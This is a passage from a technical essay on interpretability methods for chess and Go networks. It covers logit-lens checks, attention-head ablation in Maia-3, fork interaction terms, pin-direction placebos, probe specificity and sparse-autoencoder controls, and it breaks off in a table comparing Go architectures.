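These shares measure where a logit passes the +2.5 threshold, not how high it ends up. On the boards with the king relocated, about another 29% of the moves passed it one layer later, after the attention step in layer 6. Litman calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and he applied it to the raw logit, not to the logit relative to other moves.

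The logit lens needs checking too, since Maia-3's policy head was trained only on the encoder's final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes such a check for Leela. The readings at the input and after each of the 15 layers became separate players, which competed in a tournament and attempted 10,000 puzzles. If the readings are meaningful, the players should show sensible chess skill. Litman reports no similar check for Maia-3.

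### What else leaves with the queen

Deleting the queen turns the fork into a check, but it also takes the opponent's most valuable piece off the board. The knight move can no longer win anything, and the player to move may have many other good moves. The knight move remained the network's first choice on only 172 of the 500 edited boards.

Litman argues that if layer 5 were merely where the network settles on its top move, only about 34% of the check-only moves should become readable there, whereas about 70% did. He suggests that the layer may instead resolve forcing moves, which require an immediate reply. But a move can pass +2.5 without being the top choice, so the two percentages don't have to match under either explanation.

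The king can't be deleted, so Litman moved it to a square where the position was legal, the king did not defend the knight's landing square, and the knight move did not give check, even by uncovering an attack from another piece. Moving the king preserves the material but deleting the queen does not, so the comparison between 70% and 32% mixes the importance of each target with the side effects of each edit. Moving the queen to a square that the knight doesn't attack would match the king edit better.

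Control edits would help here too. A knight attacks up to eight squares from its landing square, so the experimenter could often move the king from one of these to another. This would preserve the fork, so any change in the logit would come from the king's new surroundings.

Another difficulty is that a position can meet the definition of a fork even when the fork isn't the reason to play the move. In Litman's main example, Black's knight lands on f2, where it attacks White's king on h1 and queen on d3. The move is also checkmate, so Black will never get to capture the queen, and deleting the queen leaves the move just as strong. Litman noticed this only after making the edit. A test of whether the network uses forks should exclude such positions.

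### Whether the two attacks add up

In a discussion under *watch a chess transformer think*, an earlier post about his viewing software, Litman says that a fork's logit roughly equals the sum of the logits for its two separate threats. He suggests checking this by removing one of the forked pieces and measuring the same move's logit again.

That description leaves out a baseline. Any knight move has some logit even if it threatens nothing, and adding the check-only and queen-only logits counts this amount twice. Litman's second post corrects for it by using all four boards:

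$$I = y_{\text{fork}} - y_{\text{check}} - y_{\text{queen}} + y_{\text{neither}}$$

To see why this works, write the logit as

$$y = b + \alpha k + \beta q + \gamma kq$$

where $k$ is 1 if the move gives check, $q$ is 1 if it attacks the queen, and both are otherwise 0. The baseline is $b$, and $\gamma$ is whatever the combination contributes beyond its parts. Substituting the four boards gives

$$I = (b+\alpha+\beta+\gamma) - (b+\alpha) - (b+\beta) + b = \gamma$$

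In an invented example, the logits are 0.5 with neither threat, 3.0 with only the check and 2.0 with only the attack on the queen. If the effects of the two threats add up, the fork's logit is 4.5. A logit of 6.0 would give an interaction of 1.5.

Litman had expected a positive interaction because a fork of king and queen is rare and valuable, and he thought a network would develop a separate representation for that sort of pattern. Instead, the interaction was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. He concludes that the network mostly assembles the fork from its parts, but he is unsure whether the late rise is significant.

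The late rise deserves more weight than this, because the final reading determines the network's move, whereas all the earlier readings depend on the logit lens. An interaction of 1.5 logits multiplies the odds of the move by about 4.5. The near-zero values in the early layers are less informative than they look, because the fork's own logit is still low there, and if all four logits are low, any interaction between them is low too. The best evidence for addition comes from the layers between layer 5, where the fork becomes readable, and the final rise.

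Even there, the architecture doesn't guarantee addition. The policy head multiplies the activations of the starting square by those of the landing square. If the network stored the check in one square's activations and the attack on the queen in the other's, the product would generally include a term that depends on both. A small interaction is therefore evidence about how the network combines the two threats.

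The answer also depends on whether the interaction is measured in log-odds or in probabilities. Suppose that the log-odds of the knight move are −3 with neither threat, −1 with the check, −1.5 with the attack on the queen and 0.5 with both. The interaction is then zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 5%, 27%, 18% and 62%, and the same formula applied to them gives an interaction of 22 percentage points. A network can therefore add up threats in its logits and still give a fork a much higher probability than either threat alone.

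In chess, nearly all of a fork's value comes from the interaction between its two attacks. A check by itself may achieve nothing, since the king can step away, and so can an attacked queen. Together the attacks win the queen, because the opponent has time to save only the king. If Maia-3's logits are close to additive in the two attacks, the network is favouring forks by a rule of thumb that two threats are better than one. That rule would often give the right move, but it doesn't require the network to represent why a fork works.

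Litman's measurements can't rule out a separate fork representation, because the logit lens detects only information that the policy head can already read. Monroe and colleagues found candidates for such a representation in an earlier version of the largest Maia-3 network. They trained a transcoder, which reproduces part of a layer's computation using many rarely active features, on the network's fourth and fifth layers. Some of the features were most active on squares involved in forks. Another marked squares to which the player's knight could move to give check, which is the part of the fork that remains when the queen is deleted. The network could have both kinds of feature. But Monroe and colleagues named the features by looking at the positions that activated them most, and they call their interpretability results preliminary.

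### Removing an attention head

Litman next examined the attention step of layer 5. In the example position, head 5 placed 23.8% of its attention from the knight's square on the landing square, compared with 1.6% if attention were spread evenly over the board. When he drew the head's geometric pattern, it had the shape of a knight's move.

He tested the effect of attention head 5 by calculating what it adds to the activations, subtracting that amount and running the rest of the network. Over 100 forks, the logit of the forking move fell by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27. This divides the move's odds by about 19 if the other logits stay the same. Removing any other attention head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14. The forking move was no longer ranked first in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other attention head.

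*one attention head carries knight forks in a chess*, Litman's announcement of the software library he built for this work, gives a slightly lower figure of 2.78 logits. In a sweep of all the layers over 300 forks, attention head 5 in layer 5 had the largest effect in the network. This head almost certainly matters for these moves.

An attention head that helps with strong knight moves of every kind would have produced the same results as one devoted to forks. All four boards in the two-by-two comparison involve a knight move, so differences between them can't show what the network does for knight moves in general. The ablation also involved only knight moves.

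The attention head's knight-shaped pattern was a reason for suspicion. In Maia-3, each attention score is the sum of a part based on the contents of the squares and a part called the geometric attention bias. Monroe and colleagues measured how similar each part was from one position to another, averaging over the attention heads of the largest version. The correlation was 0.77 for the geometric part but only 0.23 for the content-based part. A knight-shaped geometric pattern is therefore likely to appear on most boards, whether or not they contain a fork.

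### Forks without a knight, and knight moves without a fork

In the third post, Litman ablated the same attention head, head 5, on 250 positions where a pawn, rather than a knight, forks the king and queen. The logit of the forking move rose by 0.10 on average, whereas it had fallen by almost 3 for knight forks, so the head could no longer be interpreted as a general fork detector.

Litman then kept the knight and removed the fork. In the next table, a good move is the network's first choice, and a bad move is a legal move that ranks tenth or lower and has a probability of at most 2%. An attacking move creates a threat that needs a reply, and a quiet move attacks nothing new. He left out captures, checks, promotions and blunders.

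| Knight move | Change in its logit after ablation |
|---|---|
| Good and quiet | −0.30 |
| Good and attacking | −0.67 |
| Bad and quiet | +0.78 |
| Bad and attacking | +0.27 |

A positive number means that the move becomes more attractive without the attention head, so the head normally suppresses it. Litman calls bad, quiet moves "pointless" and concludes that the head is a "knight move auditor", whose most distinctive function is to suppress them.

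The ablation correctly showed that attention head 5 supports knight forks, since removing it makes the network reject many of them. The mistake was naming the head after the only kind of move he had tested. A component can have a real causal effect and still be mislabelled. Repeating the ablation on thousands more knight forks would not have revealed the error, but testing pawn forks did, because those are forks made by a different piece.

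The new label also has a weakness, because Litman used the network's own output to decide which moves were good and bad. Suppose a component adds a random amount to the logit of every knight move, regardless of the move's quality. The moves the network ranks first will tend to be those the component raised, and the moves it ranks near the bottom will tend to be those the component lowered. Ablating the component will then lower the first group and raise the second, even though its effect was unrelated to move quality. Some of the difference between good and bad moves may have arisen this way. Labelling the moves with a reference engine would avoid the problem.

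Selection by output doesn't easily explain why the attention head suppresses quiet bad moves more than attacking ones, and it doesn't affect the pawn forks, which Litman chose by the pattern on the board. He also tested knight moves that attacked a piece but achieved nothing, for example because the piece was defended, using 400 moves for each of four kinds of piece. Ablating the head raised the average logit by 0.56 for attacks on the queen and 0.13 for attacks on rooks, barely changed it for bishops, and lowered it by 0.11 for pawns. In one position where attacking the queen was a strong move, ablation lowered that move's logit by 1.13. The contrast is suggestive, but it compares one position with an average.

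The name "auditor" may also overemphasise suppression, because the attention head supports king-and-queen forks more than three times as strongly as it suppresses pointless moves. Describing it as a component that scores knight moves by what they threaten would cover both results. That description would also fit the two-by-two experiment, where the check and the attack on the queen both contributed, but the check contributed more.

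### Testing the label as well as the effect

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked labels more systematically in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They split Leela's layers into rarely active features, including features for parts of the attention computation. For each feature in a selection, they wrote a rule that a program could check on the board, then measured the feature's precision and recall as a detector of what the rule describes.

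One feature in layer 5 marked squares that the player's knight could reach, with 100% precision and 61.3% recall. A tactical feature in layer 3, for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen, had 71.5% precision and only 11.6% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, where several features each cover some of the cases that one rule describes.

The same exercise would have helped reveal the problem with the label "knight fork" for attention head 5. If the head's output is strong on most knight forks, the label has high recall. But the head also affects many knight moves that fork nothing, so the label's precision would be low. The early experiments tested only forks, so they measured something like recall and couldn't reveal low precision.

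Lin and colleagues also changed the features inside the network and measured the effect on move probabilities, because even perfect precision and recall would not show that a feature influences the move.

Their method splits the attention computation because a single attention head can mix several functions. In Maia-3, attention head 5 might contain one feature that supports forks and another that suppresses aimless knight moves. Ablating the whole head would then remove both, so no single label would be right for the head, and "fork detector" would fairly describe only one part of it.

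An experimenter could narrow this down with patching, by running the network on the board with the fork but replacing attention head 5's output with its output from the board without the queen. The resulting fall in the logit would show how much of the queen's contribution passes through this head. Full ablation can't show this, because it also removes whatever the head contributes to other knight moves.

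### From one knight to four kinds of piece

In September 2026, Litman extended the work to the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and to forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. He ablated every attention head at ratings from 700 to 2500. He summarised the results with a causal centre of mass, which is the average depth of the attention heads weighted by how much each one affects the move.

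Litman asked whether the rating changes which parts of the network do the computation, whereas Jiao and colleagues asked whether the rating changes the concepts that Maia-2's activations encode. In his first post, Litman predicted that tactics would become readable earlier in the network as the rating rose. Instead, the centre of mass moved towards the later layers for every kind of piece.

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from rating 700 to 2500, in layers |
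|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 |

In these positions the fork was the network's top move at every rating, so the shift isn't due to the fork becoming the top move only at higher ratings. The shift was largest at the bottom of the scale. For knights, about 63% of it came between 700 and 1200, although Maia-3's rating input, a blend of a learned "weak" vector and a learned "strong" one, changes at a constant rate.

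The early attention heads kept working. One in layer 2 contributed a roughly constant 0.5 to 0.75 logits to forks by every kind of piece. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, increased their contributions to knight forks four- to eightfold and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. As the later contributions grew, the average moved deeper. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head finds pieces worth forking, while the later ones do more specialised work, such as matching those pieces to the geometry of a knight's move.

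The shift was also much larger for forks, especially knight forks, than for other types of move. This might suggest that the network treats a fork as more than the sum of its parts. It need not conflict with the near-zero interaction in the smaller network, because the interaction measures how large a logit is, while the centre of mass measures where in the network the contributions to it come from.

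Both results can be true. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attention head in layer 2 adds 0.6 logits to any knight move, and one in layer 6 adds 0.6 for each threat.

| Knight move | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Total | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither threat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Check only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Attack on queen only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

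The interaction is $1.8 - 1.2 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0$, so the effects of the two threats add exactly. Yet the fork's centre of mass is deeper than either threat's alone, because the constant early contribution is a smaller share of the total. A deeper centre of mass is therefore not evidence that a network has a separate representation of forks.

The two results also come from networks of different sizes, and Litman leaves open whether the fork is more than the sum of its parts. Running all four edited boards through the 23-million-parameter network at several ratings would allow a direct comparison. If the final interaction grew with the rating while the contributions of the check and the attack on the queen stayed about the same, the network would be responding more strongly to the combination. If the interaction stayed near zero, the network would be giving more weight to the same two threats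 when simulating stronger players.

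## Whether an effect is specific to the concept

Changing a network's activations can change its output even if the network doesn't use the concept the experimenter meant to change. The edit may have altered a related concept or disturbed the later layers so much that their output means little. Litman had a similar problem with an attention head, which he had to relabel in *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*. The risk is greater with directions in the activations, because researchers usually compute them from two groups of boards that differ in more than the concept.

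### A pin direction and its placebo

An absolute pin is a pin against the king, so the pinned piece can't legally leave the line of attack. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies absolute pins in the 270-million-parameter chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues also probed. A linear probe on the transformer detected pins much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels.

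The researchers then tested whether pins affect the output. They computed a pin direction as a difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pin}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no pin}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation at one layer over boards with or without a pin. Changing the activations along $v$ shifted the network's value output. This shift and the successful probe together look like good evidence that the network uses the concept of a pin.

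But $v$ contains every average difference between the two groups of boards. Suppose that a layer stores the presence of a pin along a direction $u_p$ and the number of rooks, bishops and queens along another direction $u_s$. If boards with a pin have 1.5 more of these pieces on average, then

$$v = u_p + 1.5\,u_s$$

A push along $v$ would then also change the stored number of pieces, and the value output might respond only to that.

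The researchers therefore tried a placebo direction for a broader concept, in which the king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen stand on one line. Pushing equally far along this direction changed the value output more than pushing along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo can't have worked by containing a large part of the pin direction. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the network represents the two concepts separately, since two random directions in a space of 1,024 activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

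The network may use pins even though the placebo has a larger effect. Suppose that the output is $0.3p + 0.5a$, where $p$ is the activation along the pin direction and $a$ is the activation along the placebo direction. The network uses both, and a push of 1 changes the output by 0.3 along the pin direction and by 0.5 along the placebo direction. A good chess network should also use the broader concept, because an attacker in line with the king may be giving check or threatening a discovered check. This placebo should therefore affect the output. But its larger effect does undermine the inference from "the value output moved a lot" to "the network uses pins".

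Pushing equally far along the two directions may also be an unfair comparison. If boards with and without a pin normally differ by 2 units along one direction, and boards with and without the alignment differ by 8 along the other, then a push of 8 units matches the normal difference for the alignment but is four times the normal difference for the pin. It would be better to report the effects of equal pushes and also of pushes scaled to each concept's normal difference.

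Scoring the individual moves gave the researchers another reason for caution. The network's value output is a choice among buckets, each covering a small range of values. The edit often moved the output into a different bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. This can easily happen if an edit lowers the value of every move by a similar amount. In an invented example, three moves have win probabilities of 62%, 55% and 48% before the edit and 57%, 50% and 43% after it. If the buckets are one percentage point wide, every move changes bucket, but the network still recommends the first.

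A change of move is a harsh test, though, because in most positions the pin doesn't decide which move is best. A fairer test would use positions like the invented example, where White wins the pinned knight with f2–f4, and would measure that move's score relative to those of the other moves.

Minimal pairs would also give a cleaner pin direction. In that position, a black pawn on e7 blocks the pin, while the same pawn on c7 leaves it in place. The king and rook are on the same file in both cases, so averaging the activation differences across many such pairs would give a direction that isn't explained by the alignment of king and attacker. The direction would still partly reflect whether a pawn blocks the file, so the experimenter would also need pairs that break the pin in other ways.

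### Random directions, related concepts and unrelated boards

The most lenient control is a push of equal size in a random direction. If it changes the output as much as a push in the pin direction does, the pin result may only reflect a general disturbance to the network. But most random directions have little to do with anything the later layers use, so almost any direction computed from real boards is likely to have a larger effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* lists random-direction controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate an effect on behaviour.

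The probe's direction and the random direction also need the same strength and the same number of attempts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) edits an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. Strong edits could make the agent act randomly and weak ones could fail to produce the intended behaviour, so experimenters search for a strength that works. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edits OthelloGPT's internal board, trying ten values for each strength setting on every test board. If an experimenter keeps the best result for each board, the random direction must get the same search, or the comparison will favour the probe.

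A related-concept placebo is stricter because it also comes from real boards and may matter to the network. For a pin, suitable placebos include an attack on the same piece, a king in line with an attacker and the number of long-range pieces. In the Sokoban study, most probes predicted their targets accurately, but only the directions for future box movements had a strong causal effect. The directions for the agent's own movements had a mild effect, and most of the others had little. Because the researchers edited the same agent with the same method, this contrast is more informative about specificity than one successful edit compared with random noise.

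A placebo can also be too similar to its target. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on standard Othello mixed with a variant of the game. For one of the variants, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Using the other game's direction as a placebo would make nearly the same edit as the original, so its success would not be evidence against the original result.

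The strictest of these controls inserts activations from an unrelated board. These activations come from a real run, so they have a natural size and structure and carry all the other information in a real position. It helps to use two groups of unrelated boards. Both have a black knight on e5 in line with its king and a white rook, but in one group a second black piece blocks the line. The experimenter copies the activations for e5 into the run on the original board, where f2–f4 wins the pinned knight.

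| Unrelated donor board | Prediction if e5 carries the pin's status | Prediction if any foreign activations disturb the move |
|---|---|---|
| Knight not pinned | f2–f4 becomes less attractive | f2–f4 becomes less attractive |
| Knight pinned | Little change | f2–f4 becomes less attractive |

The difference between the two rows is the evidence for the pin. Unrelated donors alone can't provide it, because the same fall in f2–f4 could come from the missing pin or from using activations from an unrelated position. Nagar and Tan's unrelated-board control in tic-tac-toe could test only whether a decision transfers, not whether a single concept does.

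### A changed answer and the donor's answer

An experimenter can learn more from an edit by predicting what the new output will be, not just that it will change. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original OthelloGPT study, counted the internal board as causal only if the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept this standard but used a simpler edit in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They pushed the activations along the probe's directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the predictions changed accordingly. These results are stronger evidence than a shift in a value output, because a general disturbance to the network would have been unlikely to produce the right legal moves so consistently.

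Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, using two collections of recordings. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time, while a linear probe on the activations at the answer position reached 75.2%.

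To find out which information the models used, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They then replaced part of the receiver's activations with the donor's:

$$\tilde{h}_r = h_r + P_S(h_d - h_r)$$

Here $h_r$ and $h_d$ are the activations for the receiver and the donor, and $P_S$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen set of four directions. They compared three sets:

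- the directions that the output layer uses to score the four answers;
- four other directions from which a probe could read the emotion;
- four random directions outside the output layer's set.

They recorded how often the answer changed at all and how often it changed to the donor's emotion. The second number matters because disturbing the model can change its answer even if the effect isn't specific to the concept. If the model switches at random to one of the other three emotions, it will still pick the donor's a third of the time. A random switch is less likely to match the donor's move in a chess position with 30 legal moves, though that move may already be the network's second choice.

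Replacing the output layer's own directions changed more answers than the random replacement did in all ten combinations, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. But it significantly increased answers that followed the donor in only eight. In the other two, both with the model Phi-4-MM, counting only changed answers would have overstated the evidence for a transfer of emotion.

The directions that the probe could read had much less influence. Replacing them changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than the random replacement did, and it significantly increased donor-following in one combination, by 1.1 points. Probes restricted to three of these directions still identified the emotion with 48 to 95% accuracy. Replacing the full state confirmed that the models could respond to edits at that layer. The emotion might still influence the answer through more than four directions or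 through a nonlinear combination.

The one significant case also shows why it is useful to record logits. When Peng and Nuchged repeated the edit at different depths, the probe-readable directions had their strongest effect at layer 20. The edit there moved the logits towards the donor's emotion by 0.19 on average, which was usually too little to change the answer. A chess network might likewise raise the score of the donor's move without playing it. That would be evidence of a specific effect, though a small one.

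### Attacking the board that a probe reads

Balogh and Jelasity tested specificity with adversarial chess games, without editing activations. Their adversary tried to make the probe misread the board, but it succeeded less often than an opponent that played random legal moves. This was their first reason for doubting that the model's moves depend on the board as the probe reads it.

The detailed figures make that reason less convincing. The success rates count two kinds of failure: illegal moves and false announcements that the game has ended. For illegal moves alone, the order reverses in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Against the model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token, for example, the rate was 13.4% for the opponent that attacks the probe and 9.3% for the random one. The random opponent's games against this model also lasted much longer, at 106.5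 moves on average compared with 43.9, so the model had more opportunities to fail.

This doesn't establish a causal link either, because unusual positions could confuse the probe and the model separately. An opponent that searched directly for illegal replies still provoked them far more often, in 44.5% of games. But the weak performance of the attack on the probe is no longer clear evidence against a link.

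More specifically, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the attack were legal on the probe's board. In the same model, only 14.4% were, but nearly all should have been if the model had followed the misread board. For models trained on 500,000 games, the share was between 26 and 58%, so the connection may be stronger in weaker models. They give no baseline for how many illegal moves would be legal on a misread board by chance.

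They also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error in reading the board and one for the model's error in predicting moves. Each gradient gives the small change in the activations that would increase its error fastest. If move prediction depended on the probe's board, changes that worsened the board reading should often worsen move prediction too. But the two gradients were almost orthogonal in all 24 models, with average cosines no higher than 0.034.

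Their remaining evidence comes from the half of the models in which they trained the board probe jointly with the rest of the network. Training therefore rewarded the network for making the board readable as well as for predicting moves. In these models, the probe recovered the board almost perfectly.

| Model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token | Ordinary training | Joint training |
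|---|---|---|
| Board squares read correctly | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Legal moves in ordinary test games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Success of the strongest opponent | 97.2% | 97.6% |

The board became perfectly readable, but the model's moves did not become more reliable. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probe works independently of the part of the model that predicts moves. The result shows at least that training can create a readable board that contributes nothing to the output, as in the toy network with $a = 0$.

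A defender of probes could argue that they were applied to the wrong layer. Hazineh and colleagues suggested that OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board in the middle layers and keeps only a leftover copy in the last ones. If the chess models do the same, we would expect near-orthogonal gradients, and joint training could have improved the copy without affecting the representation that the network used.

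The probe's errors support this answer. In the model trained on 16 million human games, the ordinary probe correctly classified only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that it predicted held one. On a board with 20 pieces, that is one or two mistakes, yet the model's moves were legal 99.85% of the time in ordinary test games. The model must get at least some of its information from activations that the probe reads badly or not at all.

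The defender can also question the labels, because Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, not as "mine" or "theirs". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the two labellings in Othello and adds a baseline probe that received only the record of where discs had been placed, ignoring all flips. With black and white labels, a linear probe on the activations reached 74.5% accuracy, slightly below the baseline's 76.8%. With "mine" and "theirs", the activation probe reached 98.6% and the baseline 80.8%. The objection is weaker in chess, because pieces never change colour and Balogh and Jelasity's probes were about as accurate as Karvonen's.

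Another reply comes from the study's own results, where joint training did help the model trained on human games when play began with 30 random moves by each side. The random opponent's success rate fell from 49.5% to 34.3%, and the strongest opponent's from 86.4% to 79.7%. Each rate comes from 1,000 openings, so chance variation between openings can't easily explain the larger drop, although variation between training runs might. A readable board may therefore help when a model can't rely on familiar games. The study gives good reason to doubt that moves in ordinary play depend on the last-layer board, but it doesn't settle whether they depend on a board in an earlier layer.

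### Where a concept is readable and where it acts

The layer matters in the pin study too. In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, the probe's accuracy peaked at a different layer from the effect of patching. A researcher who edits only the layer where a probe works best could therefore miss a real effect.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied a similar gap in Llama 3.3, a language model with 80 layers. They had the model write 28 conversations about research plans, in which it played two people whose expertise ranged from high-school student to professor. Neither character stated any credentials, so the model had to infer the partner's expertise from the conversation. Probes for that expertise were most accurate at layer 8 (79%), and their accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) by layer 40.

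Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. At one layer and one position in the text, they added the difference between the two conversations' activations. They measured the effect with the formula used to calculate the share restored by patching between boards, but applied it to a last-layer probe's confidence in the source conversation's expertise level. An effect of 1 means the edit brings that confidence to its value for the source conversation. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. A random change of equal size produced no similar rise.

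This measurement does not fully support the name "used late". Adding the whole difference between two states turns one into the other, so the experiment replaced the entire state at that position. The effect of a late replacement has few layers in which to fade, and at the last layer it is 1 by construction, so the method itself produces part of the rise with depth. The near-zero result at layer 8 is more informative, but later layers could have recovered the original partner's expertise from the rest of the conversation, which was unchanged. The information at layer 8 might matter when it is consistent across the whole text.

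The main outcome is also measured by another probe, in the part of the network where the partner's expertise is hard to read. As a separate check, Okamoto and Sarti counted how many of the five most probable next tokens stayed the same. Late edits replaced about one in three, while edits at layer 8 replaced almost none. But the full probability distributions differed by only about $10^{-8}$. The edits changed the ranking of unlikely tokens and had almost no effect on what the model would write at that point.

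For board games, the policy head's output is a more direct outcome measure. An experimenter can patch a pin's activations at every layer and plot the change in the relevant move's logit beside the probe's accuracy. The experimenter should choose the best layer on one set of boards and measure the effect on another, because the largest of many noisy effects tends to be an overestimate.

### Features from partly random autoencoders

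Sparse autoencoders may seem to avoid the problem of choosing a direction, because they find features without concept labels. Researchers then look for features that match a concept. If editing those features changes the relevant output and little else, one might conclude that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this conclusion by replacing part of the training with randomness. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in the network's activations. (This encoder is separate from the board network's shared encoder.) They gave the decoder random directions and let training move each one only slightly, keeping its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

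On a benchmark for causal editing, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The score is the average of success at changing a chosen fact and success at preserving others. For example, a task might be to change a language model's belief about which country Paris is in without changing its belief about the language people speak there. The partly random autoencoders also nearly matched the trained ones in how easily a language model could describe their features, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90.

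The benchmark doesn't require a single feature to represent the country. Training selects which features to transfer from another city, and the autoencoders for the smaller language model had 73,728 features. With so many to choose from, training may find a group that produces the desired edit even if none of the features in it corresponds to a concept the network uses.

Learning the directions did help, so the result does not show that random features work just as well. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even a cosine of 0.8 allows a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, which is large in a space where random directions hardly overlap. They present their work as a criticism of the tests for autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

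There is evidence that training a chess model affects what autoencoders find in it. Shi and colleagues report that the best autoencoders on a chess language model scored 0.48 for covering properties of the board, compared with 0.11 on a copy of the model with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the trained model. But the random-weights baseline randomises the chess model and leaves the autoencoder's training intact, and coverage measures only recognition. The comparison therefore can't show whether an edit through a fork feature works better than one through a partly random autoencoder.

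*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders as tools for editing a chess model's internal board. A partly random autoencoder would be a useful control in this comparison. It should have the same number of features as the autoencoder being tested and go through the same selection for features related to forks. Amplifying randomly chosen features, as Jiao and colleagues did in Maia-2, is a weaker control because nobody selected those features for their connection to the concept.

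If the partly random autoencoder produced equally good edits, the experiment would still show that the edited activations affect the move, but it would give no reason to call any individual feature the network's representation of a fork. To support that claim, the feature would have to respond to forks in new minimal pairs, stay inactive on near misses, and change the forking move more than features selected in the same way from the partly random autoencoder.

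## Whether the outputs change when the game changes

An edit can change a network's output without changing anything important in the game, or ruin a position without affecting the output. The earlier table of four outcomes compared the output heads with a probe, but an experimenter has to compare the heads with a reference engine to find these mismatches.

| Reference engine's verdict | Output changes | Output barely changes |
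|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the game | Correct response, if the direction and size match | Missed change |
| The edit didn't change the game | False alarm | No response needed |

Each output head needs its own table. For the value head, the engine only needs to evaluate the two boards. For the policy head, it has to evaluate the candidate moves on both boards, because an edit can make the second-best move much worse without changing the best move or the value of the position. If the policy head then gives the second-best move less probability, it is responding to a real change.

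The experimenter should decide in advance how large a change has to be to count. For example, a threshold of 0.3 logits for the value head is about 80 centipawns under the Lichess conversion. If the engine's evaluation of an edit varies by more than that between search depths, the pair doesn't belong in any of the four cells.

### Rings of stones in KataGo

In Go, a player captures a group by filling its last liberty, whatever the group's shape. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Their program sets up positions in which KataGo lets it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs can beat this program, yet it won all 1,048 games against a KataGo network that played without search and had an extra rule against passing too early. It also won 72% of its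 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

A minimal pair could test whether the ring itself is responsible. The experimenter would recolour or shift a stone or two to break the ring, and keep only pairs in which the game stays essentially the same. A large difference between KataGo's evaluations of the two boards would count as a false alarm in the table, because the evaluation would depend on a shape that the rules ignore. The difference alone wouldn't show which evaluation was wrong, but KataGo's losses would suggest that it was the one for the board with the ring.

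Breaking the ring may also change its number of liberties, so the experimenter should count them on both boards. A suitable control would recolour or shift a stone elsewhere in the group while keeping the ring closed. If the evaluation changes sharply only when the ring opens, the number of edited stones can't explain the change.

Choosing a reference engine is harder here than usual. A convenient reference is the same network with search. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lan and others (2022), who added two moves to a Go board and made KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions. With a search of 800 positions, KataGo's estimate of the win rate hardly changed, which suggests that the two moves didn't matter much. But the search relies on the same network, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. It clearly does in ring positions, where the attack usually succeeds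 even against a search of ten million positions per move. A better reference would be a solver that reads out the capture itself, or a strong human player.

Another weakness of the experiment with two added moves is that KataGo may have been responding to the move history instead of to the stones. The network also receives the recent moves as input, and the edited history implied that it had just played a seemingly poor move.

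The reference engine also has to use the rules that the network was trained on. Another program by Wang and colleagues won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained with, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. An engine that treated those stones as captured might score the position as a win for KataGo when it passed.

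### Rings and ladders with a different architecture

KataGo may misjudge rings because convolutions combine information from neighbouring points, while a ring can stretch across much of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues compared two ten-block Go networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). One used only convolutional blocks. The other, ResTNet, replaced three of these with transformer blocks, which let any point exchange information with any other. They trained both networks on the same million games by strong human players.

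| Measure | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
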